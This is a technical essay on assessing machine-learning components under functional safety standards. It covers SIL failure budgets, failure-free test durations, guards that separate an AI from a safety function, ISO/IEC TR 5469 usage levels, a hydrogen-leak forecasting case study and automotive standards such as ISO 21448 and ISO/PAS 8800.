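- **Validation.** Developers use machine learning because it generalises to cases they did not define in advance, which makes it hard to check that it has learned the correct function.
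- **Attacks and missing causality.** Small changes to an input can mislead the software, and a pattern it has learned may have no causal basis.

The standard's usual methods rely on tracing each system requirement down to a piece of software and then testing that piece. Training prevents this tracing because the requirements never pass through a design that a person can follow. The drafters conclude that developers must keep the usual methods and add others. The engineers of Deutsche Bahn's inspection robot, who apply EN 50716 voluntarily, would face all four problems once they settle on a SIL.

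### Spending part of the failure budget on the model

Braband and Schäbe propose a way to include a learned component in the existing failure-rate calculation. Safety engineers normally reserve the permitted rate of dangerous failures for hardware and rely on prescribed methods for software. A learned component will sometimes be wrong even if nobody made a mistake in building it, so Braband and Schäbe treat its errors as random failures and assign them part of the permitted rate. The component's probability of error must then be known, although nobody can predict each answer.

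They illustrate this with a system that sorts objects into two classes, "left" and "right", by a single measured number X. To make the danger concrete, suppose that "left" stands for an area with a person in it and "right" for an empty one. In each class, X follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean mₗ and standard deviation σₗ for "left", and mᵣ and σᵣ for "right". The system answers "left" if X is at most a threshold z and "right" otherwise. It can make two kinds of error:

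α = 1 − Φ((z − mₗ)/σₗ), the probability of calling an occupied area empty

β = Φ((z − mᵣ)/σᵣ), the probability of calling an empty area occupied

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The first error can injure somebody, while the second only stops the machine unnecessarily. Raising z makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

In practice nobody knows the means and standard deviations, so the system has to learn them from examples. From n examples of occupied areas, it calculates an average m and a standard deviation s. Both could be off by chance, so Braband and Schäbe replace them with pessimistic values, which bring the occupied class closer to the threshold and spread it more widely:

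pessimistic mean = m + t · s/√n

pessimistic standard deviation = s · √((n − 1)/c)

Here t and c come from the t and chi-squared distributions with n − 1 degrees of freedom. They are chosen so that each pessimistic value has only a small probability γ of not being pessimistic enough. Braband and Schäbe describe the bounds for the means this way in their text, but their printed formulas reverse the two signs. The probability of a dangerous failure is at most α + 2γ, where α is calculated from the pessimistic values and one γ is added for each value that could be wrong.

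For SIL 1, the probability of dangerous failure on demand must not exceed 0.1. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm, then split the algorithm's 0.05 into α = 0.025 and 2γ = 0.025.

With 100 examples of occupied areas, these formulas require a threshold about 2.56 estimated standard deviations above the average. If the true mean and standard deviation were known, 1.96 would be enough. At 2.56, the fitted curve predicts one missed person in about 190, but the developer may claim only one in 20 because the curve was fitted to a small sample.

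Braband and Schäbe invite the reader to repeat the calculation for SIL 4, where they use a limit of 0.0001. Dividing that limit in the same proportions gives α = 0.000025 and γ = 0.0000125, and with 100 examples the threshold has to be about 6.1 standard deviations above the average. A sample of 100 will seldom contain a value more than three standard deviations out. With 10,000 examples the required distance falls to about 4.2, which is still further out than nearly all of the examples. The SIL 4 claim therefore depends on the curve keeping its assumed shape where the developer has hardly any data.

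Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true model is known, and they note that a developer would have to justify the bell curve in practice. They also cite four small data sets that Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. Their summary statistics agree to at least two decimal places, so an assessor who saw only those statistics would approve all four. But the data sets look completely different when plotted. One follows a curve that a straight line can't fit, and another contains a single outlier that tilts the whole line.

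A neural network makes this harder because its developer hasn't chosen a simple curve that somebody could check. Braband and Schäbe cite a mathematical result that a network with one layer and enough nodes can approximate any continuous function, but this does not show that training has found a suitable network, or that the training data resemble what the machine will encounter. They also point out that a single misclassified training example may represent a whole region of similar inputs, so the failure rate in service could be much higher than one would estimate by counting training errors. They therefore want either perfect classification of the training data or a good calculation of the error probability, with errors weighted by importance.

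The allowed error rate is also much lower when the component works continuously. For continuous operation, SIL 1 allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and the algorithm might again be allotted half of that. Suppose that it judges one image per second and that every missed person leads to harm. At 3,600 judgements an hour, it may miss a person in about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ of them, compared with 5 × 10⁻² in the on-demand example for the same level. Successive images are much alike, so errors would cluster and the true requirement would be less extreme. Even so, an error rate that would be excellent for an image classifier in a laboratory can be far too high here.

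Braband and Schäbe set a research challenge as a next step. Suppose points in a plane belong to two classes according to an unknown rule. Under which checkable assumptions could someone write a safety argument that meets a recognised standard? They think that if nobody can do this in two dimensions, at least some kinds of AI are ruled out for safety-related use.

### How long a failure-free test would have to run

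A developer might hope to avoid the model analysis by testing the finished component for long enough. The required time follows from a short calculation. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To reject a rate of λ or worse with 95% confidence, the developer needs a test so long that a component with that rate would pass by luck only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 3. Therefore

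T ≈ 3/λ

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Each SIL covers a range of failure rates, so the result depends on which end of the range the developer wants to prove. The years below assume one machine running continuously, 8,760 hours a year.

| Level | Test for the highest rate in the band | Test for the lowest rate in the band |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁵ hours (34 years) | 3 × 10⁶ hours (340 years) |
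| SIL 2 | 3 × 10⁶ hours (340 years) | 3 × 10⁷ hours (3,400 years) |
| SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁷ hours (3,400 years) | 3 × 10⁸ hours (34,000 years) |
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁸ hours (34,000 years) | 3 × 10⁹ hours (340,000 years) |

Braband and Schäbe state, without a derivation, that SIL 1 requires 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours and SIL 4 requires 3 × 10⁸. The SIL 1 figure matches the strict end of its band, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, but the SIL 4 figure matches the lenient end, 10⁻⁸. At the same end of each band, SIL 4 requires a thousand times as many hours as SIL 1, not a hundred times as in their figures. A developer who only has to get inside the SIL 1 band needs a tenth of the hours they state.

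A fleet of 500 machines, each running 16 hours a day, accumulates about 2.9 million hours a year, roughly enough for the strict end of SIL 1. The same fleet would need about a century for the lenient end of SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe report that developers find it hard in practice to collect so many failure-free hours, and conclude that model analysis remains necessary.

The calculation is also valid only if the machines are alike and work in similar surroundings, and if someone notices every dangerous failure, including those that hurt nobody. A single dangerous failure raises the required hours from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. The hours count only for the version tested, so a developer who retrains the network has to start again or show that the old hours still apply. Frequently updated software may never stay unchanged for long enough to finish the test.

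Functions that act only on demand are easier to test. The same rule gives 3/p successful demands for a failure probability p, which is 30 at the lenient end of SIL 1 and 30,000 at the lenient end of SIL 4. These numbers double if the algorithm may use only half the failure budget. Such functions seldom have to act in practice, so testers must stage the demands. For a person detector at the lenient end of SIL 1 with half the budget, this means 60 different people in realistic positions, lighting and clothing, because 60 pictures of one colleague would count as little more than one demand.

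### The step at the lowest level

Statistical testing of a learned component at SIL 1 can be feasible, particularly for functions that operate on demand. The greater burden is the documented development, in-depth analysis of the model and independent assessment that SIL 1 also requires, and no one has settled which methods an assessor should accept. Most of these requirements disappear below SIL 1. The 2025 IEC draft keeps the exemption for single systems below SIL 1. In railways, the dash in EN 50716 also applies only below SIL 1.

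The cost of meeting a level jumps at a threshold, whereas most engineering costs rise gradually with the risk. In the earlier example, the machine's owners accept one injury in 10⁷ hours. If one wrong output in 90 injures somebody, the controller may be wrong 9 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour and needs SIL 1. If the figure is one in 110, the limit becomes 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the controller needs no level. The risk hardly differs between the two cases. Analysts would have to observe roughly 10,000 wrong outputs to tell the two figures apart, so in practice they choose one by judgement. They may work for the company that would pay for the assessment. The risk analysis that Braband and Schäbe require for every exclusion depends on estimates of this kind.

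A developer can avoid the requirements that start at SIL 1 by making the machine safer, for example by putting a fence around a robot or fitting a steering motor too weak to overpower the driver. But the developer can also avoid them without changing the machine, by lowering the estimate of how often people come near, assuming with more confidence that they will step aside, or leaving the shift when the guard is open for cleaning out of the intended use. This is an argument about incentives, and it doesn't show how often developers give in to them. Still, a sceptical reviewer should look first at exclusions that would fail if one estimate were slightly less favourable. The independent assessment that might catch a favourable estimate comes with a level, so a component that falls just below SIL 1 can miss that check as well.

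## The case for keeping AI outside the safety function by separation

A developer can also let a learned component run a dangerous process and make a conventional protective system, or guard, responsible for safety. The guard stops the process when it becomes unsafe, and only the guard gets a safety integrity level (SIL). Braband and Schäbe accept this arrangement as long as a hazard and risk analysis determines the guard's level.

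Process plants have long used guards like this against failures of their ordinary controllers. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), a set of slides for an online meeting of automation engineers, gives the example of a pressure vessel. Pressure sensors feed a programmable safety controller, which closes a shutdown valve when the pressure passes a limit.

Suppose an AI sets the heating and feed of such a vessel to increase its output. If the AI overheats the vessel, the pressure rises and the safety controller cuts off the fuel. The owners lose a batch, but nobody gets hurt. The safety controller's program is a short rule about one number, which assessors can check with established methods. The AI's trained network, which they can't check that way, stays outside the part that needs a safety integrity level.

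Separation works only if conventional equipment can recognise the danger and there is a safe state to switch to. Pressure, for example, is one number with a known limit, and a heater can be switched off. Recognising a person in a camera image is harder. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, which describes a hydrogen warning system, notes that a conventional controller may not handle image data reliably. A guard that depends on such data would probably need a learned component, and that component would need a safety integrity level.

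### When a controller can go without a level

A controller doesn't lose its safety role merely because it has a guard. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 covers control systems as well as protection systems, and a controller is safety-related if its owners rely on it to keep the risk tolerable. The standard's exemption below SIL 1 doesn't apply either, because it covers only a single system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own. Here the controller and guard determine the risk together.

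Part 1 of IEC 61508 therefore has separate conditions for a controller that places demands on a guard. IEC summarised them in an explanation from 2005, which the automation company Omron reproduces in *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System*. To leave the controller without a level, the analysts must:

- allow for a dangerous failure rate higher than 10⁻⁵ per hour;
- adequately demonstrate that the controller achieves the rate they allow for;
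- determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes;
- ensure that it is separate from and independent of all safety-related systems.

IEC's explanation cites the clause as 7.5.2.4, its number in the first edition. Clause 7.5 still covers the overall safety requirements in the 2010 edition, but anyone citing the paragraph to justify an exclusion should check its number and wording in the edition they are following.

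Analysts may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for an AI without a safety integrity level (SIL), however good its record. That rate is the upper end of the SIL 1 band for continuous operation. Claiming 10⁻⁶ would credit the AI with SIL 1 performance without the work SIL 1 requires, and analysts could then fit a weaker guard. Under the limit, they must assume that the AI fails dangerously, on average, at least once in about eleven years of continuous running.

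By the rule of three, demonstrating even that modest rate requires running one machine for 34 years without a dangerous failure, or 34 similar machines for one year. Analysts need less evidence to claim a higher rate. To claim one dangerous failure a year, they need about three years without one. They can also make no claim about the AI's failure rate and design the guard as if the AI failed all the time.

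Developers of conventional software sometimes rely on a record of earlier use, an approach called "proven in use". They document the conditions of use, show a sufficiently low rate of dangerous failures, and analyse how the new use differs from the old one. The designers of the hydrogen system consider it an open question whether this approach transfers directly to AI. A change that hardly affects a conventional controller, such as a new supplier of raw material, may give a learned component inputs unlike its training data.

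The AI in the vessel example could overheat the contents, overfill the vessel, or mix two ingredients in a ratio that makes them react too fast for the valve to help. A pressure limit protects well against overheating but perhaps not at all against the fast reaction, in which case the analysts need another sensor or a device that restricts the ratios the AI can command. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, a post on an engineers' forum, advises engineers to design, install, operate and maintain controllers that are not safety-related so that controller failures do not place demands on the protective system more often than its designers anticipated.

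Suppose that the AI and the guard use the same pressure sensor, and the sensor sticks at a low reading. The AI heats the vessel harder because the pressure seems low, and the guard doesn't act because it gets the same reading, so a single fault both creates the danger and disables the protection. If the sensor sticks like this once in 100 years, an accident will happen about that often, even if the rest of the guard is perfect. Separate sensors remove this problem, but the AI and the guard may still share other things, such as a valve or a network through which the AI could change the guard's pressure limit.

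### The guard's level depends on how often the AI fails

Suppose that the owners of the vessel accept one accident in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁴ a year, and that an accident always follows if the guard fails when it has to act. Then

accident rate = demands per year × probability that the guard fails on demand

If the analysts claim the lowest rate they can for the AI, 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the AI places 0.088 demands a year on the guard. The guard may therefore fail on at most 10⁻⁴ / 0.088 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³ of those demands, which is in the SIL 2 band.

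Some years later the raw material has changed, and the AI now causes a dangerous situation every three years. At 0.33 demands a year, the guard may fail on only 3 × 10⁻⁴ of them, which requires SIL 3. The AI still has no SIL, but the guard, which nobody has modified, is now one level short. If the guard only just met its original target, an accident will happen about once in 2,600 years, almost four times as often as the owners accepted.

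| Dangerous failures of the AI | Demands a year | Guard may fail on | Guard's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ per hour (too good to claim without a level) | 0.0088 | 1.1 × 10⁻² | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 0.088 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| One in three years | 0.33 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| One a year | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |

A smaller change could also raise the requirement to SIL 3, because the original guard was close to the edge of its band. SIL 3 is required for any AI that fails more often than once in ten years.

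A guard that faces more than one demand a year is no longer in low-demand mode. The accident rate then can't exceed the guard's dangerous failure rate, however badly the AI behaves, as with the blade machine whose cover the operator lifts many times a day. To stay within 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, the guard must fail dangerously at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which is near the strict end of SIL 3. In this example, owners who know nothing about the AI's failure rate need a guard one level higher than owners who can prove the best rate IEC lets them claim. Moving up one level may be much cheaper than collecting that proof.

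Owners who discover too late that their guard is one level short can test it more often. A stuck valve can go unnoticed until it is needed, so engineers test guards at intervals. The average probability of failure on demand is roughly half the dangerous failure rate multiplied by the test interval. If yearly tests gave 1.1 × 10⁻³, testing every three months gives about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is just enough for the AI that fails every three years. However, more frequent testing only lowers the figure for random hardware failures. It does little about mistakes in the guard's specification or software, which its developers tried to avoid using the methods for SIL 2.

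### Drift and retraining

*Drift* is a change in a model's performance that happens because the data it receives, or the relationship it has learned, no longer matches its training. Myklebust and colleagues note that, in operation, an AI component's environment can depart from its training environment, a new camera can have a different resolution, data can go missing, and someone can manipulate the inputs. A change to other software that supplies the AI with data can also cause problems. None of these events changes the AI's own code or parameters, so a procedure that reopens the hazard analysis only when someone modifies the AI would miss them.

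Retraining can correct drift, but ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), warns that further observations can bias a model towards common situations and away from rare but real ones. If a model keeps improving in service, it also gradually moves away from its tested behaviour, which undermines the earlier verification.

An AI can also place more demands on its guard without doing anything its developers would count as a mistake. Suppose the vessel yields more product at higher pressure and the developers reward the AI for yield. Each new version may run the vessel closer to the limit, where ordinary fluctuations trip the guard more often. The developers would see steady improvement until the shutdowns became expensive. They could prevent this drift by penalising the AI for approaching the limit, or by having a conventional device keep the normal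 operating pressure well below it.

Owners could try to detect drift by counting how often the guard acts, but this is slow for a single plant. Suppose they investigate whenever it acts twice within three years. If the AI causes 0.088 demands a year, as the analysts assumed, this happens in only about 3% of three-year periods, so two shutdowns would be a strong warning. But if the AI has drifted to one demand every three years, the guard would act two or more times in only 26% of such periods. In the rest, the owners would get no warning, although their guard was one safety integrity level short throughout.

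An operator of 50 similar plants would expect about 4 demands a year at the assumed rate and 17 after the drift, an increase that is easy to notice if somebody collects the records centrally. The operator of a single plant can get earlier information by recording how close the pressure comes to the limit each day. Neither method helps much with a failure mode that develops suddenly.

Myklebust and colleagues propose a fuller arrangement. A monitoring component watches the AI's inputs, internal processes and outputs for outliers and drift, and informs a human supervisor, who decides whether to switch to a backup. An updating component retrains the model offline, and the developers then verify it again. They propose this mainly for the rare case in which AI is part of the safety function, and note that existing functional safety standards don't cover the additional work. The arrangement is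 also useful for an AI outside the safety function, because the guard's level depends on an assumed failure rate for the AI, and drift can make that assumption false.

If the owners rely on this monitoring to keep the demand rate low, they have to show that it works, which takes some of the effort they hoped to avoid. They can avoid relying on it by giving the guard the safety integrity level it would need if the AI failed constantly. Monitoring then reduces unnecessary shutdowns, and if it fails, the accident rate stays within what they accepted.

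### Usage levels and technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Besides AI that performs a safety function, ISO/IEC covers in TR 5469 the use of conventional safety functions to protect equipment that an AI controls. The report sorts uses of AI by six *usage levels*, which describe the AI's role and its effect on the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
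| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but without automatic decisions, for example for diagnostics |
| B1 | Only a tool for developing the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Only a tool for developing the safety-related system, without automatic decisions |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Not part of the safety function, and unable to affect it because of sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour |

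These are not integrity levels. Level D sets no reliability requirement for the AI, whereas ASIL D is the strictest integrity level for cars.

The other half of the scheme is the technology class, which the draft third edition of IEC 61508 also uses. Developers can build and review class I technology entirely with existing methods. These methods are not enough on their own for class II, and they do not work for class III. The class depends partly on how well people understand the model. ISO/IEC explains that a model can be transparent and complete enough to show that it meets safety requirements when a known scientific relationship connects its inputs and outputs. This is hard to show when nobody has a scientific model of the process, which is often why AI is used.

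Developers have to consider the usage level and the class together. Within a safety function, they can handle a class I technology like other software, but a class II technology needs additional methods, and for class III there is no established way to justify the risk.

At level D, by contrast, the class hardly matters. The hydrogen system's designers say developers can use an AI at this level because established risk reduction measures still apply, and the model may update itself in service. A class III network that could not control the shutdown valve at level A1 could therefore run the whole process at level D. A manufacturer benefits from level D over level C, where the class still matters. Which of the two levels applies depends entirely on whether the segregation and control are "sufficient".

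TR 5469 also describes designs that can make an AI less dangerous, including a conventional backup that takes over when something goes wrong, a supervisor that restricts the AI to a safe range of actions, and several different models that vote. All of them can help separate the AI from the harm, but the backup and the supervisor become safety-related if the owners rely on them to make the risk tolerable.

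TR 5469 is a technical report, which contains guidance and no requirements, so nobody can comply with it as they would with IEC 61508. ISO and IEC are working on a successor with requirements, the technical specification TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. Its examples will include conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Until the specification is published, a manufacturer that claims level D is relying on its own reading of the guidance.

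### A hydrogen warning system designed for level D

Niclas Flehmig, Mary Ann Lundteigen and Shen Yin, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give a detailed example of such a claim in their study of a system for bunkering compressed hydrogen, which means transferring it from shore to a ship as fuel. Hydrogen has no colour or smell, ignites very easily, and can burn at concentrations between 4% and 75% in air. The study concentrates on leaks in the enclosed space on the ship where the pipes connect to the tank.

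A conventional emergency shutdown system protects the operation by automatically closing the valves and stopping the pumps when its sensors detect hydrogen above the 4% limit. A shutdown is expensive and disruptive, and ordinary sensors show only the present concentration. The designers therefore want to warn operators earlier, so that they can reduce the flow, switch on ventilation or start water sprinklers before a shutdown is needed.

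In the first ten seconds after a sensor registers a leak, the AI uses the sensor readings to estimate how much gas is escaping, averaging the results of seven small neural networks. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value together with a range, then forecasts the gas concentration throughout the space and how uncertain each forecast is. Operators see the forecast on a display, which may recommend a measure but can't carry one out.

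The designers trained and tested the models on 32 leaks, 22 from experiments and 10 from computer simulations, 6 of which repeated experiments. The leaks took place in a channel 5.8 metres long with one open end and 29 sensors, not in a ship. The estimated leak rate was wrong by 0.052 grams per second on average, compared with a mean rate of 0.35 in the data. The forecast concentration in the air was wrong by about 1.8 percentage points, and the sensors are accurate to 1 point.

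However, the average error of 0.018 applies when the second model receives the true leak rate. In a real leak that rate is unknown, so the model has to use the first stage's estimate, and the average error rises to 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, which is considerable against a limit of 4%. With an error of that size, the model could forecast 2.5% when the real concentration is 5%, which is already flammable. The average concentration in the test data was about 10%, so errors near the limit may be smaller, but the designers don't report them separately.

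The forecast ranges are cautious. When the designers checked the second model on its own, its 95% ranges contained 99% of the measured values. But the ranges were 12.8 percentage points wide on average, so many of those near the limit will include both safe and flammable concentrations. An operator who acts whenever the range reaches 4% will often act unnecessarily, while looking only at the central forecast gives up the protection the range provides.

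The errors are also largest for the most dangerous leaks. Few of the training leaks exceeded 0.8 grams per second, and above 1.0 the neural networks severely underestimated the leak. The forecast concentration is then too low, so, in the designers' words, the system "would underestimate hazards when the leak is most severe". They regard the average loss of accuracy as acceptable because the shutdown system doesn't depend on the forecast. The system also fixes its estimate of the leak rate after ten seconds, on the assumption that leaks are roughly constant. If a crack widened later, the forecast would still use the earlier, smaller rate.

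The designers claim usage level D because the AI can only advise, while the shutdown system uses conventional logic, reaches its required SIL without the AI, and acts automatically at the limit whatever the forecast. They qualify this claim, saying the design is "intended to satisfy" level D on their interpretation of TR 5469 and calling it an initial baseline and a proof of concept. They have not yet built the input checks and AI monitoring meant to catch unreliable forecasts.

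### Level D or level C?

The AI and the shutdown system use the same sensors, with the readings copied to the AI. This doesn't in itself contradict level D, because a fault in the AI can't reach the shutdown system if data can pass only from the sensors to the AI. The arrangement is also less dangerous than the shared sensor on the pressure vessel, where a low reading made the AI create the danger. This AI controls nothing, and a faulty sensor doesn't make a pipe leak.

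Because the forecast and the shutdown system share sensors, the forecast can't count as a second, independent protection. If a sensor near the leak reads too low, the shutdown may come late and the display may also falsely reassure operators. The owners would therefore be wrong to multiply the shutdown system's probability of failure by the probability that operators miss the leak, as if the two were independent.

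A false all-clear is a more serious problem for the claim. Suppose an operator would have switched on the ventilation but sees a low forecast and waits. The concentration reaches 4% and the shutdown system has to act, which might not have happened without the AI. The forecast has caused another demand on the shutdown system, though it has not made the system less likely to work.

How much this matters depends on the demand rate the analysts assumed. Suppose that once in two years there is a leak that will reach the limit unless somebody acts, and that an accident follows if the shutdown system then fails. The owners again accept 10⁻⁴ accidents a year. The shares of leaks that operators stop in time are also assumptions:

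| Situation | Leaks stopped by operators | Demands a year | Shutdown system may fail on | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for operators | None | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Operators without the AI | 60% | 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Operators with good forecasts | 90% | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| Operators with misleading forecasts | 20% | 0.4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |

If the analysts give operators no credit, the shutdown system is good enough for every leak. Misleading forecasts can then at worst remove the benefit of the operators' help, and the claim to level D is sound. If the analysts give operators credit for what they achieve without the AI, misleading forecasts double the demands on the shutdown system from 0.2 to 0.4 a year, and a system that only just met its target no longer does. The AI then affects the risk from outside the safety function, which is much closer to the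 description of level C.

The forecasts affect safety most if the owners take credit for the shutdowns the AI system prevents. Once it had prevented most shutdowns for a few years, somebody might conclude from the low demand rate that SIL 2 was enough. If the shutdown system failed on 2 × 10⁻³ of demands, misleading forecasts would then cause 8 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, eight times the rate the owners accepted.

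Supporters of level D could reply that the safety function is to close the valves when the concentration reaches 4%, and that no forecast changes whether the valves close. The number of demands would then be a matter for the hazard analysis and not an effect on the safety function. The wording of level D allows this reading, but under it almost any AI that controls a process with a separate guard would qualify, even if it drove the process into danger every week. Under Part 1 of IEC 61508, analysts cannot ignore these demands, because they must justify the failure rate they assume.

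The purpose of the hydrogen system also points towards level C. Its designers want the forecasts to reduce how often the shutdown system has to act, so they can't assume that wrong forecasts will leave that demand rate unchanged. Level C is the better description unless the analysis gives the shutdown system a SIL that is sufficient for every foreseeable leak without help from the operators. The study describes the shutdown system as meeting its required SIL on its own but doesn't state the demand rate behind that SIL, so an assessor can't tell which case applies.

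## The case that a component without a level can still cause harm

The hydrogen forecasting system underestimated the largest leaks even though nothing in it had broken. Car engineers call this a *performance insufficiency*, a wrong output from a component that has no fault. Automotive grades come from an analysis of faults, so a learned component can end up without a grade and still steer a car into another because it misjudged the scene.

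### Faults and performance insufficiencies

ISO 26262's definitions exclude such errors. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and malfunctioning behaviour as behaviour that departs from the design intent. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) compare these definitions with those of other standards and conclude that ISO 26262 implicitly assumes that a system which carries out its design intent perfectly will be safe.

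This assumption failed in a case that led to a recall. A manufacturer had programmed a driving automation system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The behavior was dangerous even though the cars did exactly what their designers intended.

Learned perception can be dangerous even when the designers intended the right thing. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. This can happen even when the camera, computer and code have no faults.

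Suppose a car's camera computer breaks down dangerously once in 10 million hours of driving, and its network dangerously misreads a lane marking in low sun once in 10,000 hours. Misreadings would then be 1,000 times as common as breakdowns, so a computer ten times as reliable would remove less than 0.1% of the risk. A second computer running the same network wouldn't help much either. If one of the two breaks, their results differ and the car can react. But both will misread the same marking in the same way, so comparing their results won't reveal the error.

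The boundary between faults and insufficiencies is partly a convention. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus, tracked its front half but ignored its back half, and drove into the bus. One engineer might call this a software fault and another a limit of the tracking method. ISO accepts that insufficiencies could count as systematic faults but treats them separately because they need different measures.

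### What ISO 21448 requires

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from *functional insufficiencies*. These include performance insufficiencies, such as a limited perception range, and inadequate specifications, such as one that lets a cruise control follow the car ahead too closely. An insufficiency leads to harm only when a *triggering condition* activates it, which in the braking example is whatever made the sign look like a car.

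ISO 21448 applies to functions whose safety depends on situational awareness derived from complex sensors and processing algorithms. These include emergency braking and every level of driving automation from 1, where the driver and the system share control of the car's motion, to 5, full automation. ISO doesn't intend the standard for established functions with well-trusted verification methods, such as airbags. Its scope doesn't depend on a function's automotive grade, so it covers a hands-off driving feature whether the grade is D or QM.

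Developers specify the function, identify the hazards it could cause and evaluate the risk. They then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could lead to those hazards, including foreseeable misuse by the driver. Where the risk is too high, they improve the function or restrict its use. They test it in known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and keep monitoring it after release.

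Developers decide when the risk is low enough by setting an *acceptance criterion*, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres, which they might derive from traffic statistics. They also set a *validation target*, the result they must demonstrate to argue that they meet the criterion. If the criterion is one event per million kilometres, the rule of three gives a target of three million kilometres without an event for 95% confidence. Unlike an automotive grade, this evidence depends on how often the component errs.

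ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision in October 2025, but it remains current.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard, that tailors ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in production vehicles. Its scope includes output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI and matching requirements for its data, then test the AI, analyse its errors and monitor it in operation. They also have to argue, with evidence, that the AI in their project is safe enough. ISO explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for one set of detailed requirements to suit every project.

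| Document | Source of harm | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults | Electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | Functions that need awareness of the situation from complex sensors |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI elements, with or without a fault | AI to which developers can foreseeably allocate safety requirements |

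ISO/PAS 8800 covers some AI that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines a similar case, an AI that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. It applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 and treats them as sufficient for a system without complex sensors.

ISO/PAS 8800 contains no hazard and risk analysis and relies on the two older standards for it. If the fault analysis ends in QM and nobody analyses the intended function, nobody will allocate a safety requirement to the AI, and the condition for using ISO/PAS 8800 is never met. The intended uses of ISO/PAS 8800 correspond to usage levels A1, A2 and C in ISO/IEC TR 5469, so a manufacturer that claims level D for a component also places it outside the guidance in ISO/PAS 8800.

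Even when developers apply ISO/PAS 8800, another gap remains. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard assumes that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI, such as error rates. The paper argues that this has not been done for Level 3 systems, where the car drives itself but a user must be ready to take over.

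### A hands-off driving feature rated QM

Abbaspour and colleagues argue that a QM component can still be hazardous, using the example of a feature that lets the driver of a Level 2 car take both hands off the wheel. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. The feature is meant only for certain roads, such as divided motorways with clear lane markings. The car offers it only when it determines, partly through learned perception, that it is on such a road.

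The danger arises on an ordinary road that runs close to a motorway. The system wrongly locates the car on the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

In the fault analysis, Abbaspour and colleagues list this as unintended activation, with a lateral collision as the hazardous event. They rate the severity S2, the exposure E2 and the controllability C2, which gives QM and requires no safe state. Their analysis of the intended function gives the same severity and controllability but has no exposure class. They read ISO 21448 as requiring a residual risk assessment when both ratings are above zero, so this hazard needs one.

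They then draw a tree of possible causes, including a learning problem in the perception software. They assume the residual risk exceeds the acceptance criterion and derive a requirement for diverse sensors to confirm the car's location. From this they develop nine more detailed requirements for the AI.

### Why the rating came out as QM

The two analyses differ little on the hazard. The fault analysis already included the wrong activation and a collision with severe injuries. The grading rules allowed the team to stop there, but the rules for the intended function required them to continue.

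That permission depends on the exposure class. With S2 and C2, the event is QM at E1 and E2, ASIL A at E3 and ASIL B at E4. Raising either the severity or the controllability rating by one class at E2 would also give ASIL A.

Abbaspour and colleagues don't justify the E2 exposure rating. They write that the event is not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. But the integrity level depends on severity, exposure and controllability, not on who is responsible. The C2 controllability rating already accounts for the driver's ability to prevent the harm.

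The analysts' description of the situation, "erroneous activation in roads close to highway", is also a problem because it combines the road with the malfunction. Exposure should describe only how often the car is on such a road. If they chose E2 partly because wrong activations seemed rare, they used the component's expected reliability to lower the requirement on its reliability.

Low exposure is plausible in a region with few roads beside motorways, but harder to defend in a city where service roads run along them. A commuter who spends six minutes of every hour's drive on such a road is there 10% of the time. The average over all owners will be lower, but the study gives no figure. If the manufacturer sells the car widely, E3 seems at least as defensible as a lower rating. At E3 the feature would need ASIL A and would no longer be an example of a QM function.

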